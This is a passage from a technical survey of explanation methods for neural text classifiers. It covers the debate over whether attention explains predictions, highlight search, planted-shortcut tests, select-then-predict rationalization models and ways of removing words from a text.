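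Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The original weights come from a component that was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and searched for new ones separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens, and the search has to preserve only one output number, so it can choose from a very wide range of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second explanation does not refute the first, since attention may provide one explanation among several.

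They then checked whether attention mattered in these tasks. When they forced all attention weights to be equal, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. If a network performs just as well without learnt attention, changing its attention proves little, so they dropped the news tasks. They also trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points. On short film reviews the copies had similar attention patterns, but on hospital notes of patients without diabetes the patterns varied widely. Some of the variation that Jain and Wallace had found was therefore no greater than retraining produces.

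Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours, and they fixed how much each word counted. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes notes |
|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learnt by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Attention of the recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
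| Attention of a trained adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The adversary in the last row was their fairer version of the search for alternative weights. They trained a complete second network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. For each text, its training minimised

difference in prediction − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. On film reviews, one such network had attention patterns well over halfway to the maximum possible difference, although its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Complete networks with very different attention and nearly the same output therefore do exist. Their attention was usually a poor guide for the simple network, although on a task about types of anaemia it worked as well as the original's.

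The simple network's results show that ordinary attention picks out informative words, but the recurrent network may not have relied on those words, since a classifier doesn't necessarily use every word that is good evidence for a label. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that anyone looking for the one true, faithful account of a prediction should hesitate before using attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not the ground truth either. Madsen and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the correlation test, since low agreement may be due to errors in either score.

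So the two sides agree that attention in these networks is not arbitrary, and that it is not the only possible explanation of a prediction. They did not settle whether a high weight on a word causes the prediction, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. Some later work combines attention with other information. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed tokens in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. It flipped sooner when they ranked tokens by attention weights combined with their gradients than when they used attention weights alone.

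### Searching for the best highlight

If sufficiency is the standard for a good highlight, one can skip the scores and search directly for the highlight with the best sufficiency. A nine-token review has only 36 possible two-token highlights. A 120-token passage has about 10¹⁶ possible twelve-token highlights, so a search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Hase and colleagues propose Parallel Local Search, which looks for a highlight that scores well on either sufficiency or comprehensiveness. It starts ten runs, each from a random highlight of the required length. In each trial, a run swaps one highlighted token for one outside the highlight, and swaps again if any run has already tried the result. It keeps the new highlight only if the chosen measure improves. With 100 trials per run, one explanation takes 1,000 forward passes. The search hides tokens by blocking the network's attention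 to them, so it always feeds the classifier altered inputs.

To make the comparison fair, most methods had the same budget of about 1,000 passes per explanation. One competing method, random search, tries 1,000 random highlights and keeps the best. It is much stronger than the usual random baseline, which draws highlights without testing them. The table shows results for BERT classifiers with standard fine-tuning, in percentage points of confidence.

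| Task | LIME: suff. / comp. | Random search: suff. / comp. | Parallel Local Search: suff. / comp. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 20.0 / 82.2 | −1.5 / 87.4 | −1.7 / 88.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2.2 / 52.0 | −0.6 / 55.8 | −1.2 / 72.8 |
| Findings of medical trials | −16.1 / 47.6 | −17.1 / 42.8 | −20.8 / 56.3 |
| Fact-checking | −0.2 / 33.9 | −1.5 / 32.5 | −2.0 / 37.7 |
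| Reading comprehension | −5.2 / 39.8 | −7.4 / 35.3 | −10.2 / 40.0 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in all five tasks. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with classifiers also trained on incomplete texts, and random search won 9 of the 10 comparisons across both kinds of classifier. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in three of the five tasks with standard classifiers. Parallel Local Search had the best scores throughout the table, although its lead over LIME on the last comprehensiveness score is negligible.

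LIME's poor sufficiency is less surprising given that it uses its passes to fit a linear model and never measures the sufficiency of a highlight. On short texts, 1,000 random trials can also cover many of the possible highlights. A text of 24 tokens, about the average for the sentence pairs, has only 276 two-word highlights. On film-review sentences short enough to test every highlight, Parallel Local Search matched the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness. Random search was within 0.2 points of the best on both.

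The advantage also depends on how many highlights one needs. One set of LIME scores gives highlights of every length, while a search must be rerun for each length. When Hase and colleagues divided 1,000 passes among four lengths, search methods did better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and worse in 8.

De Cao and colleagues had raised a more basic objection to searching for explanations. Suppose a classifier counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search might return a single 8, because that is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", even though the classifier counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault would lie with the goal given to the search. That is fair, but it limits what their results show. Parallel Local Search optimises sufficiency and comprehensiveness better than LIME, but whether its highlights are more faithful depends on how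 much one trusts those measures on altered text. On the medical trials, the classifier was 21 points more confident with the chosen highlights than with the full text. The hidden words may have been evidence against the prediction, or the search may have found word combinations on which the classifier behaves strangely.

### Optimising a mask with MaRC

MaRC, one of the two methods whose highlights the legal expert judged, also searches for a highlight, but it adjusts all words together using gradients. Brinner and Zarrieß describe it in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. Each word i gets a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method mixes the text x with an uninformative input b:

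kept = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

removed = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b

With λᵢ near 1, the word is present in the kept version and absent from the removed version. MaRC starts from some mask and changes it step by step to minimise

−L(kept) + L(removed) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

where L is the logarithm of the probability of the class to be explained. The term −L(kept) enforces sufficiency, because it is small when the kept words alone support the class. The term L(removed) enforces comprehensiveness by penalising evidence left outside the highlight. Ω_λ is proportional to the square of the average mask value and keeps the highlight short.

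Compactness, a preference for connected passages over scattered words, comes from the way MaRC builds the mask. Each word has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and its influence on the mask value of a word d places away is

wᵢ × exp(−d² / σᵢ)

Each mask value is the sigmoid of the sum of these influences. With a width of 1, a word passes 37% of its weight to its immediate neighbours, and with a width of 10 it passes 90%. Ω_σ rewards large widths, so neighbouring words tend to be highlighted or left out together. The method can still draw a sharp boundary if the other terms favour one.

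For b, Brinner and Zarrieß use padding tokens, the filler that brings texts in a training batch to equal length. They argue that the classifier learns to treat padding as uninformative because it appears regardless of a text's content. But many programs block attention to padding during training, and a classifier trained that way would have learnt little about it. The intermediate mixtures that MaRC tries are also inputs that no real text produces.

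Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier, averaging sufficiency and comprehensiveness over highlights from 5% to 95% of the words. MaRC's highlights agreed best with human markings, and its lead was largest for whole passages (0.163, against 0.125 for the next method). Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records each change in the output, did better than MaRC on both sufficiency (−0.015 against 0.028, where lower is better) and comprehensiveness (0.728 against 0.518). A method that hides stretches of text also had slightly better sufficiency than MaRC, and one version of integrated gradients had slightly better comprehensiveness.

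They also removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed. Without the L(removed) term, comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304. Without Ω_σ, the preference for connected passages, agreement with human highlights fell from 0.163 to 0.091, but comprehensiveness rose slightly to 0.535 and sufficiency worsened only to 0.036. This preference therefore made the highlights more like people's, but not clearly more faithful. Explaining a long text takes two to three minutes, which is too slow for many uses.

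### Planting a known answer

The comparisons of Parallel Local Search and MaRC score highlights by hiding words, so they depend on the same kind of altered text that many methods use to produce highlights. Bastings and colleagues avoid this by teaching the classifier a known rule. They add made-up tokens to part of the training data so that these tokens determine the label, then check whether a method ranks them highest.

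They planted three types of shortcut:

- A single token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by their order.

The planted examples made each training set 20% larger. To confirm that a classifier had learnt the rule, Bastings and colleagues tested it on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Every classifier trained with the planted examples scored at least 99.7% on these texts, while classifiers trained without them scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

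The next table shows what share of the top-ranked tokens in long film reviews were planted. It counts the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The recurrent network is an LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. Integrated gradients and LIME use the best-suited placeholder for each network among those tested here, which is [MASK] as the baseline for integrated gradients in BERT and the unknown-word symbol elsewhere.

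| Method | LSTM: single / context / order | BERT: single / context / order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |

For BERT, the simple gradient norm is clearly best, although critics had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it finds only about half of the tokens when the rule involves two. Gradient times input is perfect on the LSTM's single-token rule but finds just 35% of the tokens when context matters. This matters for the attention dispute because Jain and Wallace's gradient score is essentially the size of gradient times input. Their score was probably a reliable standard of comparison where one word decided the output, but much less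 reliable where the output depended on a combination of words.

Small details could matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm reduced the method's success with BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. This may explain why plain gradients did so badly for Hase and colleagues, who summed the entries. Summing gives the same ranking as averaging, and both let positive and negative entries cancel. Their version reached a comprehensiveness of only 7 points on the sentence pairs, compared with 82 for LIME.

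The baseline made a large difference to integrated gradients. On the single-token rule in long reviews, their score for BERT was 0.59 with a zero vector, 0.99 with [MASK] and 0.28 with padding. On short reviews, padding was the best baseline. LIME usually did better with the unknown-word symbol than with [MASK], scoring 0.88 against 0.62 on the context rule in short reviews, for example. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning included unknown-word symbols but no [MASK] symbols. If so, some of LIME's errors come from unfamiliar input rather than from how the classifier reads ordinary text.

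All these results come from single training runs and two kinds of network. More importantly, planted rules are clear-cut and use words that appear nowhere else, whereas the evidence in a real review is spread over many words of varying strength. A method that finds a planted token may still rank the remaining words badly. Madsen and colleagues add that the test applies to a classifier trained on altered data, not the one a developer wants to explain. Bastings and colleagues found that the best method varies with the network and the task, so a method's success on planted data is weak evidence that it will work on another classifier. The protocol is more useful to a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a specific rule, because they can plant a similar rule in their own data and train the same type of network on it.

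*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses artificial texts that contain no clues to the label. In one dataset, each text is a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas, and neither the position nor the type of a token should help predict the label. If a scoring method keeps favouring certain positions or punctuation marks across runs and datasets, the paper counts that as a bias of the method. But the classifier itself might have developed that preference while trying to learn an unlearnable task, in which case the scores would be accurate.

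*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants shortcuts in film reviews and also applies its methods to unmodified reviews. In one unmodified negative review that ends "then God bless Steve Hawkes", LIME scores "then" highest, while a method based on the network's attention heads scores "bless" highest. "Bless" seems more plausible to a person, but the review has no planted shortcut to check that judgement against.

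## Classifiers that choose a highlight before they predict

An alternative to explaining a finished classifier is to build one that predicts from a highlight alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits this task between two networks. A selector reads the whole text and outputs a binary mask. A predictor then receives only the tokens marked with a one and outputs the label. Both networks learn from the labels alone, without annotated highlights. The predictor in such a select-then-predict model trains on incomplete texts throughout, so a review reduced to two words is an ordinary input for it.

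### Learning a yes-or-no choice

Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews whose labels were ratings between 0 and 1. For a text x with label y and a mask z, the cost is

cost(z, x, y) = (prediction from the kept tokens − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first penalty counts the kept tokens, and the second counts the switches between kept and dropped tokens. The second penalty favours phrases over scattered words. Suppose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.01 and 0.02. In the review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", the highlight "but … superb" keeps two tokens and has three switches, so its total penalty is 0.08. The highlight "acting is superb" keeps three tokens but has only one switch, so its total penalty is 0.05.

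Neural networks learn by small adjustments, but a mask digit can only jump between zero and one. The selector therefore outputs probabilities, and training minimises the average cost over masks drawn from them. Lei and colleagues use the identity

∇ E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) · ∇ log p(z | x)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters and E is the average over masks. The program can draw a few masks, compute the cost of each, and estimate the gradient from them. This technique is called REINFORCE.

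The gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose the selector keeps "superb" with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.01 with the word and 0.30 without it. The estimated gradient for the raw score behind that probability is 0.005 when a draw keeps the word and −0.15 when a draw drops it. The average is −0.0725, and training moves against the gradient, so on average it correctly makes the word more likely to stay. But a single draw that keeps "superb" would make it slightly less likely to stay.

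Many later models use the Gumbel-softmax technique instead. For each token, they compute

m = σ((a + g) / τ)

where a is the raw score for keeping the token, g is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. With a = 1 and g = 0.5, m is 0.82 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. The result is close to a yes-or-no choice at low temperatures, but it still changes smoothly with a, so the gradient can pass through it.

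On the beer reviews, 96.3% of the words selected for the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of those selected using attention weights. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. Lei and colleagues had first chosen reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated, since otherwise words about taste could also predict the rating for appearance. These results measure plausibility, because they compare the selected words with people's judgements of what each sentence is about.

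Models differ in what the predictor receives in place of a dropped word. Lei and colleagues define the predictor's input as the selected words alone, which makes it shorter than the original text. Many later models multiply each embedding by its mask digit, so a dropped word becomes a zero vector that still marks the word's position.

### FRESH: training the parts separately

Joint training is unstable, and the selector often ends up keeping everything or nothing. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid it with a method called FRESH. Its four authors include both sides of the earlier dispute over attention, and the method doesn't require them to settle it. FRESH has three steps:

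1. Train a BERT classifier on complete texts and compute importance scores for their tokens, for instance from attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens, or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the kept text.

The scores in the first step do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the highlight is meant to explain the second classifier. The table compares the best variant of each method by F1 score.

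| Task (share of text kept) | Complete text | Joint training, as in Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses little on long texts but a lot on single sentences, where 20% is three or four words. It is also much more stable than the joint method. Across five training runs on the single sentences, FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the joint method scored between 0.47 and 0.84.

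Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 texts per task from the highlights alone. People classified 92% of the film reviews correctly from unbroken passages chosen by FRESH, and 84% from randomly chosen passages of the same length. In reading comprehension, the figures were 69% and 65%. Much of what people could infer from the highlights therefore came from how much text they saw rather than which text was selected.

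### Testing the guarantee

Jain and colleagues call these highlights faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the highlighted words, so any other word can affect its output only by influencing the selection. They acknowledge that this does not explain why the selector chose those words or how the predictor used them.

The selector reads the whole text, so leaving its choice unexplained is a serious gap. Suppose training produces a selector that keeps a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones, and a predictor that has learnt this code. The predictor could then label reviews correctly from the punctuation mark alone, and the highlight would not show which words led the selector to choose that mark.

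| Review | Kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin, but the acting is superb. | , | 0.97 |
| The plot is thin, but the acting is worse. | . | 0.03 |

Both reviews contain one comma and one full stop, so the punctuation alone does not indicate the label. Replacing "superb" with "worse" reverses the decision, although the predictor never receives either word. The guarantee still holds literally, since the predictor used only the comma. The highlight also gets an ideal sufficiency of zero, because the predictor is just as confident when given the comma directly. The length penalty in the loss function also favours this solution, since one comma is shorter than "the acting is superb".

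A selector can also encode the label in the position of the words it keeps. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that keeps the first word for one class and the last word for the other. If dropped words become zero vectors, the predictor can infer the label from where the zeros are, whatever the words are.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real models leave such traces. They trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from its binary mask alone. The table gives the separate network's accuracy in percent.

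| Data | Chance | Masks from joint training | Masks from FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Long film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |

The masks contain information about the decision, though less with FRESH in these four datasets. Separate training doesn't remove this information, because the importance scores come from a classifier that has already learnt the task. In another test, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted decisions from the length of the text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On the long film reviews, these features gave 51.2% accuracy when taken from the full texts and 57.8% from the highlights of jointly trained models.

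Neither test proves that a predictor used the code, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that it did. Some of the signal may not come from a code. If praise tends to come at the end of a review and complaints in the middle, a selector that simply picks the relevant words will also produce masks that differ by class. The tests do show that the construction alone does not rule out a code.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

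A selector can hide its decision even when it highlights meaningful words. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learnt that "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, but it has also learnt from human highlights, which avoid such words. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. If it passes that word only when it has classified a review as negative, "disappointed" becomes a reliable sign of the negative class, and the predictor also predicts negative. A developer would think the model had understandably misread "disappointed", when the actual cause was "Iran".

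According to Jacovi and Goldberg, readers understand a highlight either as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. Select-then-predict models guarantee neither. The highlight need not be a neutral summary, because the selector may already have determined the decision, and it is not evidence for an earlier decision, because the official decision comes after the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg call such explanations misaligned with the reader's expectations, and Hase and colleagues later applied the idea to ordinary classifiers.

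Their remedy, which they call predict-select-verify, reverses the order. A classifier first decides on the complete text, then a selector picks a highlight, and the classifier must reach the same decision from the highlight alone. The selector cannot influence the original decision, and accuracy on complete texts does not suffer. Because the classifier must handle both complete and partial texts, they add randomly highlighted inputs to its fine-tuning.

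If a classifier outputs "positive" for an empty text, an empty highlight passes the check for every positive review, so the selector also needs a standard for what counts as meaningful evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg propose contrastive highlights, which explain why the classifier chose one class instead of a particular alternative.

### Controlling the words left out

In the comma example, the words outside the highlight still reveal the label. Yu and colleagues use this to detect codes by adding a third network, called the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the dropped words. If L is the predictor's loss and L′ the complement predictor's loss, the selector pays an additional penalty proportional to

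max(L − L′ + h, 0)

The penalty is zero when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's loss, L, by at least the margin h. Suppose L is 0.03 and h is 0.5. If the selector keeps only the comma, the complement predictor can use "superb" and might reach a loss of 0.05, which gives a penalty of 0.48. If the selector keeps "the acting is superb" and the complement predictor does no better than chance, with a loss of 0.69, there is no penalty.

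Yu and colleagues also let the selector predict the label first and use that prediction when choosing words, which makes the hidden decision explicit. They tested both changes on sentences about a beer's appearance.

| Model | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the dropped words |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Joint training with complement control | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
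| Selector predicts first, with complement control | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without complement control, the selector that predicts first does almost perfectly by the usual standard, because its accuracy is close to the 87.1% achieved on the complete text. But a network given only the text outside the highlight does nearly as well, so most of the ordinary evidence is outside the highlight. Complement control lowers that network's accuracy to 73.6%, which is still far above chance.

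Yu and colleagues prove that a highlight with the desired properties minimises their objective, but not that training will find it. Their condition on dropped words also can't rule out every code the selector might use to pass the label to the predictor. A selector could keep "superb" plus a comma in one review and "worse" plus a full stop in the other. The dropped words would then reveal little about the label, while the predictor could still rely on the punctuation.

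### The maximum-mutual-information criterion

Most select-then-predict models follow one principle, whatever their architecture. They look for the highlight Z that provides the most information about the label Y, within limits on length and fragmentation:

maximise I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the highlight, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 1 bit. If highlights make the label 95% certain, about 0.29 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits. H(Y) does not depend on the highlight, and the loss of the best possible predictor equals H(Y | Z). Minimising the prediction loss therefore maximises the mutual information.

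The criterion concerns how words relate to labels in the data, not how a particular classifier makes its predictions. Researchers therefore tend to judge these models' highlights by their overlap with human markings. Most percentages in the rest of this section are F1 scores for this overlap, which measure plausibility.

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) examines what happens when two parts of a text both predict the label. In "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic.", the second sentence predicts the smell rating well because beers that taste good usually smell good too. The first sentence is more informative, but with limited data and random sampling, the selector may choose the second. The method rewrites the selected words to fit the opposite label, adds the altered reviews to the training data, trains a new selector, and repeats. If the selector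 chooses the right part often enough, the link between taste and the smell rating weakens with each round.

In a simplified mathematical model, this process converges only if the first selector's error rate is below a threshold. Above that threshold, each round makes the selector worse, until it settles on the wrong aspect. The method's highlights matched human markings better than its competitors' did on six datasets written by people and two generated by a language model.

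In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) object to the criterion itself because it gives little reward for completing a highlight. Their example is a restaurant review with the phrases "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much". Suppose one phrase makes the label 95% certain and both make it 99% certain. The first phrase then adds 0.71 bits and the second only 0.21. The selector therefore gains little by including the second phrase, even if a reader wants all the evidence.

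They checked this on beer reviews by replacing some of the human-marked words with random words from the same review. Accuracy and loss improved much more slowly once more than about 60% of the marked words were present. The marked words are partly redundant, which is also why "great" and "liked" got low scores earlier. This is a fault only if the reader wants more evidence than the prediction needs.

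### Links created by selection

The comma example also shows that an uninformative word can become informative because of how the selector chooses it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that this can happen even when the data contain no misleading correlations. Suppose every review contains a comma, half the reviews are positive, and an untrained selector happens to keep the comma in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Then

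P(positive | review contains a comma) = 0.5

P(positive | selector keeps the comma) = 0.6

The predictor learns only from selected text, so it starts to associate the comma with praise. Training then pushes the selector to keep more commas in positive reviews, which strengthens the link. In one positive beer review, the selector of a standard model kept only a full stop, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge they picked this example for effect.

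Their main experiment trains the selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no prediction goal, so its selections should be essentially random. A predictor trained on these selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a classifier trained on complete reviews. That classifier was only about 58% accurate when given the same selections. They conclude that the selections contained little real evidence and that the predictor had learnt meaningless patterns.

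The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised fragments of the training reviews. The 58% may also understate the evidence in the selections, since it comes from a classifier trained on complete reviews and tested on fragments unlike anything in its training. The experiment does show that a predictor can do very well on its training data with useless highlights, in which case its loss is a poor guide for the selector.

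Liu and colleagues counter this with an attacker, a third network that selects words which make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor has learnt that a comma means praise, the attacker can select a comma from a negative review. They train the predictor to output 50% for the attacker's selections while it continues to learn from the ordinary ones. This raised agreement with human markings from 48.8% to 57.8% for beer appearance and from 33.5% to 47.1% for hotel service. Attacks on the trained predictor succeeded only about half the time, which is chance level.

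In a mixed review, however, the attacker may pick real evidence for the other class. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor can still learn to classify such evidence correctly, with confidence of at least 0.75, as long as positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The method therefore makes the predictor less reliant on codes but somewhat less confident on real evidence. All the results on text come from a single random seed, so small improvements are weak evidence.

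### Looking for the inputs a network uses

*Breaking Free from MMI* replaces the selector's goal altogether. Instead of rewarding highlights that predict the label, it rewards those that produce a strong response inside the predictor. If Enc(Z) is the predictor's final list of numbers for a highlight Z, the selector minimises

−log ‖Enc(Z)‖

where ‖Enc(Z)‖ is the length of that list as a vector. The predictor still learns from the labels in the usual way.

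The idea relies on the fact that the tables of weights in a trained network often respond strongly to a few directions in the input and hardly at all to others. In an extreme case, a table might keep the first number of its input and set the second to zero. It would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0), which has length 3, and (0, 5) into (0, 0), which has length 0, although both inputs have length 5. A long output suggests that the input contains something the network has learnt to use.

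In the test with partly replaced human markings, the length of Enc(Z) rose faster as more of the marked words were present, so the new goal did not have diminishing returns. Agreement with human markings rose from 66.5% to 72.7% for beer appearance and from 35.6% to 39.8% for hotel cleanliness. Combining both goals raised agreement further, to 75.2% and 40.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loss helps more early in training and the length of the output helps more later.

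This approach comes closer to identifying what the network uses, but a strong response does not show which class the words support. It also may not remove codes. If a predictor has already learnt to rely on commas, it could respond strongly to them, which would reward the selector for keeping them.

### Trouble with pretrained encoders

Much of the work on select-then-predict models used small recurrent networks. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing them with BERT made the highlights worse. On beer aroma, the standard method's agreement with human markings fell from 44.9% with a three-layer recurrent network to 32.0% with BERT. For a more recent method, it fell from 56.5% to 38.4%.

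Yuan and colleagues also counted outright failures, where the model predicted the right label from a highlight that included at most 20% of the words humans had marked and consisted of at least 30% punctuation and function words. BERT failed this way on 47.7% of the test reviews, and recurrent networks did so much less often.

They blame the similarity of BERT's token representations. Every layer mixes information between tokens, so by the last layer the lists of numbers that represent different tokens are much alike. Yuan and colleagues found that these lists vary far less within a text in the last layer than in earlier ones, in BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called ELECTRA. A selector that uses the final representations has trouble telling "superb" from "the", because the representations of both words contain information about the whole review.

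Their remedy uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers as the selector and the other five as the predictor. Two of the selector's layers remove irrelevant tokens step by step, so that they stop influencing the rest. During training, the predictor also learns from the complete text. The table shows agreement with human markings for BERT models that keep about 10% of each review.

| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma |
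|---|---|---|
| Standard joint training | 25.2% | 32.0% |
| Best earlier method | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Length of the predictor's output | 49.9% | 57.6% |
| Divided BERT | 56.8% | 64.0% |

The two 2025 methods were tested in separate experiments that copied the same earlier results, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Most of the gain from dividing BERT comes from the new selector, since the scores were still 55.0% and 59.5% without the extra training on complete texts.

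Dividing one network raises a new doubt about faithfulness. Yuan and colleagues describe the predictor's input as the selected words, but the later layers of BERT normally receive the output of the earlier layers, which already mixes information from all the tokens. If the predictor receives this output, removing the other tokens at that point does not remove their influence. The highlights could then match human markings very well without the guarantee that motivated the design, that the prediction depends only on the highlighted words.

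### One classifier that marks its own evidence

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) drops the requirement that a model choose a highlight before it predicts. The paper lists six common problems with select-then-predict models: noisy sampling, a single highlight for all classes, selectors that make the decision themselves, poor agreement with people, lower accuracy, and "interlocking". Interlocking occurs when the predictor adapts to poor early highlights and then gives the selector feedback that favours similar ones.

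Their model is a single network that reads the complete text and outputs both the class probabilities and a separate mask for each class. As in MaRC, the masks take smoothed values between 0 and 1, and blending the text's embeddings with padding gives a kept and a removed version of the text, here for each correct class. For a text x with the single correct class c, training minimises

loss(x) + loss(kept) + max(P(c | removed) − α, 0) + penalties for long or fragmented masks

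The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the complete text. The second rewards masks whose marked words are enough to predict the correct class. The third penalises leaving words outside the mask, but only if those words raise the probability of c above a small threshold α. The loss varies smoothly with the mask values, so training needs no random draws.

The network scores altered versions of its inputs, but training uses those scores only to improve the masks, not to make the network better at classifying altered inputs. The highlight therefore cannot determine the decision, which has already been made, and Brinner and Zarrieß expect no loss of accuracy. They tested the method on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where one paper may address several hypotheses and so need several highlights. On both, they report that its highlights agree better with human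 markings than those of any earlier method they compared.

The change also removes the original guarantee, because the classifier reads every word before it predicts. Whether a mask is faithful now depends on how the classifier scores the blended inputs, but it was trained only on complete texts.

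## Ways to take a word out of a text

However a program removes a word, the classifier still receives a complete input, so an importance score always compares the original text with another text. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as simulations of removing part of an input. The methods differ in how they remove that part (the replacement method), which output they measure, and how they summarise the effect. Hase and colleagues point out that explanations often appear without any mention of the text used for comparison.

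### Six replacements for one word

Suppose we want to take "thin" out of "the plot is thin but the acting is superb".

| Method | What the classifier receives | Length | Positions of later words | Grammar and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the plot is but the acting is superb | 8 | each moves one place left | broken sentence with no sign of a gap |
| Unknown-word symbol | the same nine places, the fourth filled by the symbol | 9 | unchanged | a word the vocabulary lacks |
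| Mask symbol | the plot is [MASK] but the acting is superb | 9 | unchanged | a hidden word, if the classifier still treats the symbol as in pretraining |
| Zero vector | nine embeddings, the fourth all zeros | 9 | unchanged | numbers that stand for no word |
| Blocked attention | nine embeddings, the fourth cut off from the rest | 9, of which 8 count | unchanged | broken sentence with a gap in the numbering |
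| Averaging | several copies, with "weak", "thin", "simple" and so on | 9 | unchanged | complete sentences with different meanings |

Deletion can also leave a natural sentence with the opposite meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the plot is not bad" gives "the plot is bad".

The unknown-word symbol normally stands for text that the vocabulary cannot represent. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so it very rarely uses this symbol, and fine-tuning may include few examples of it.

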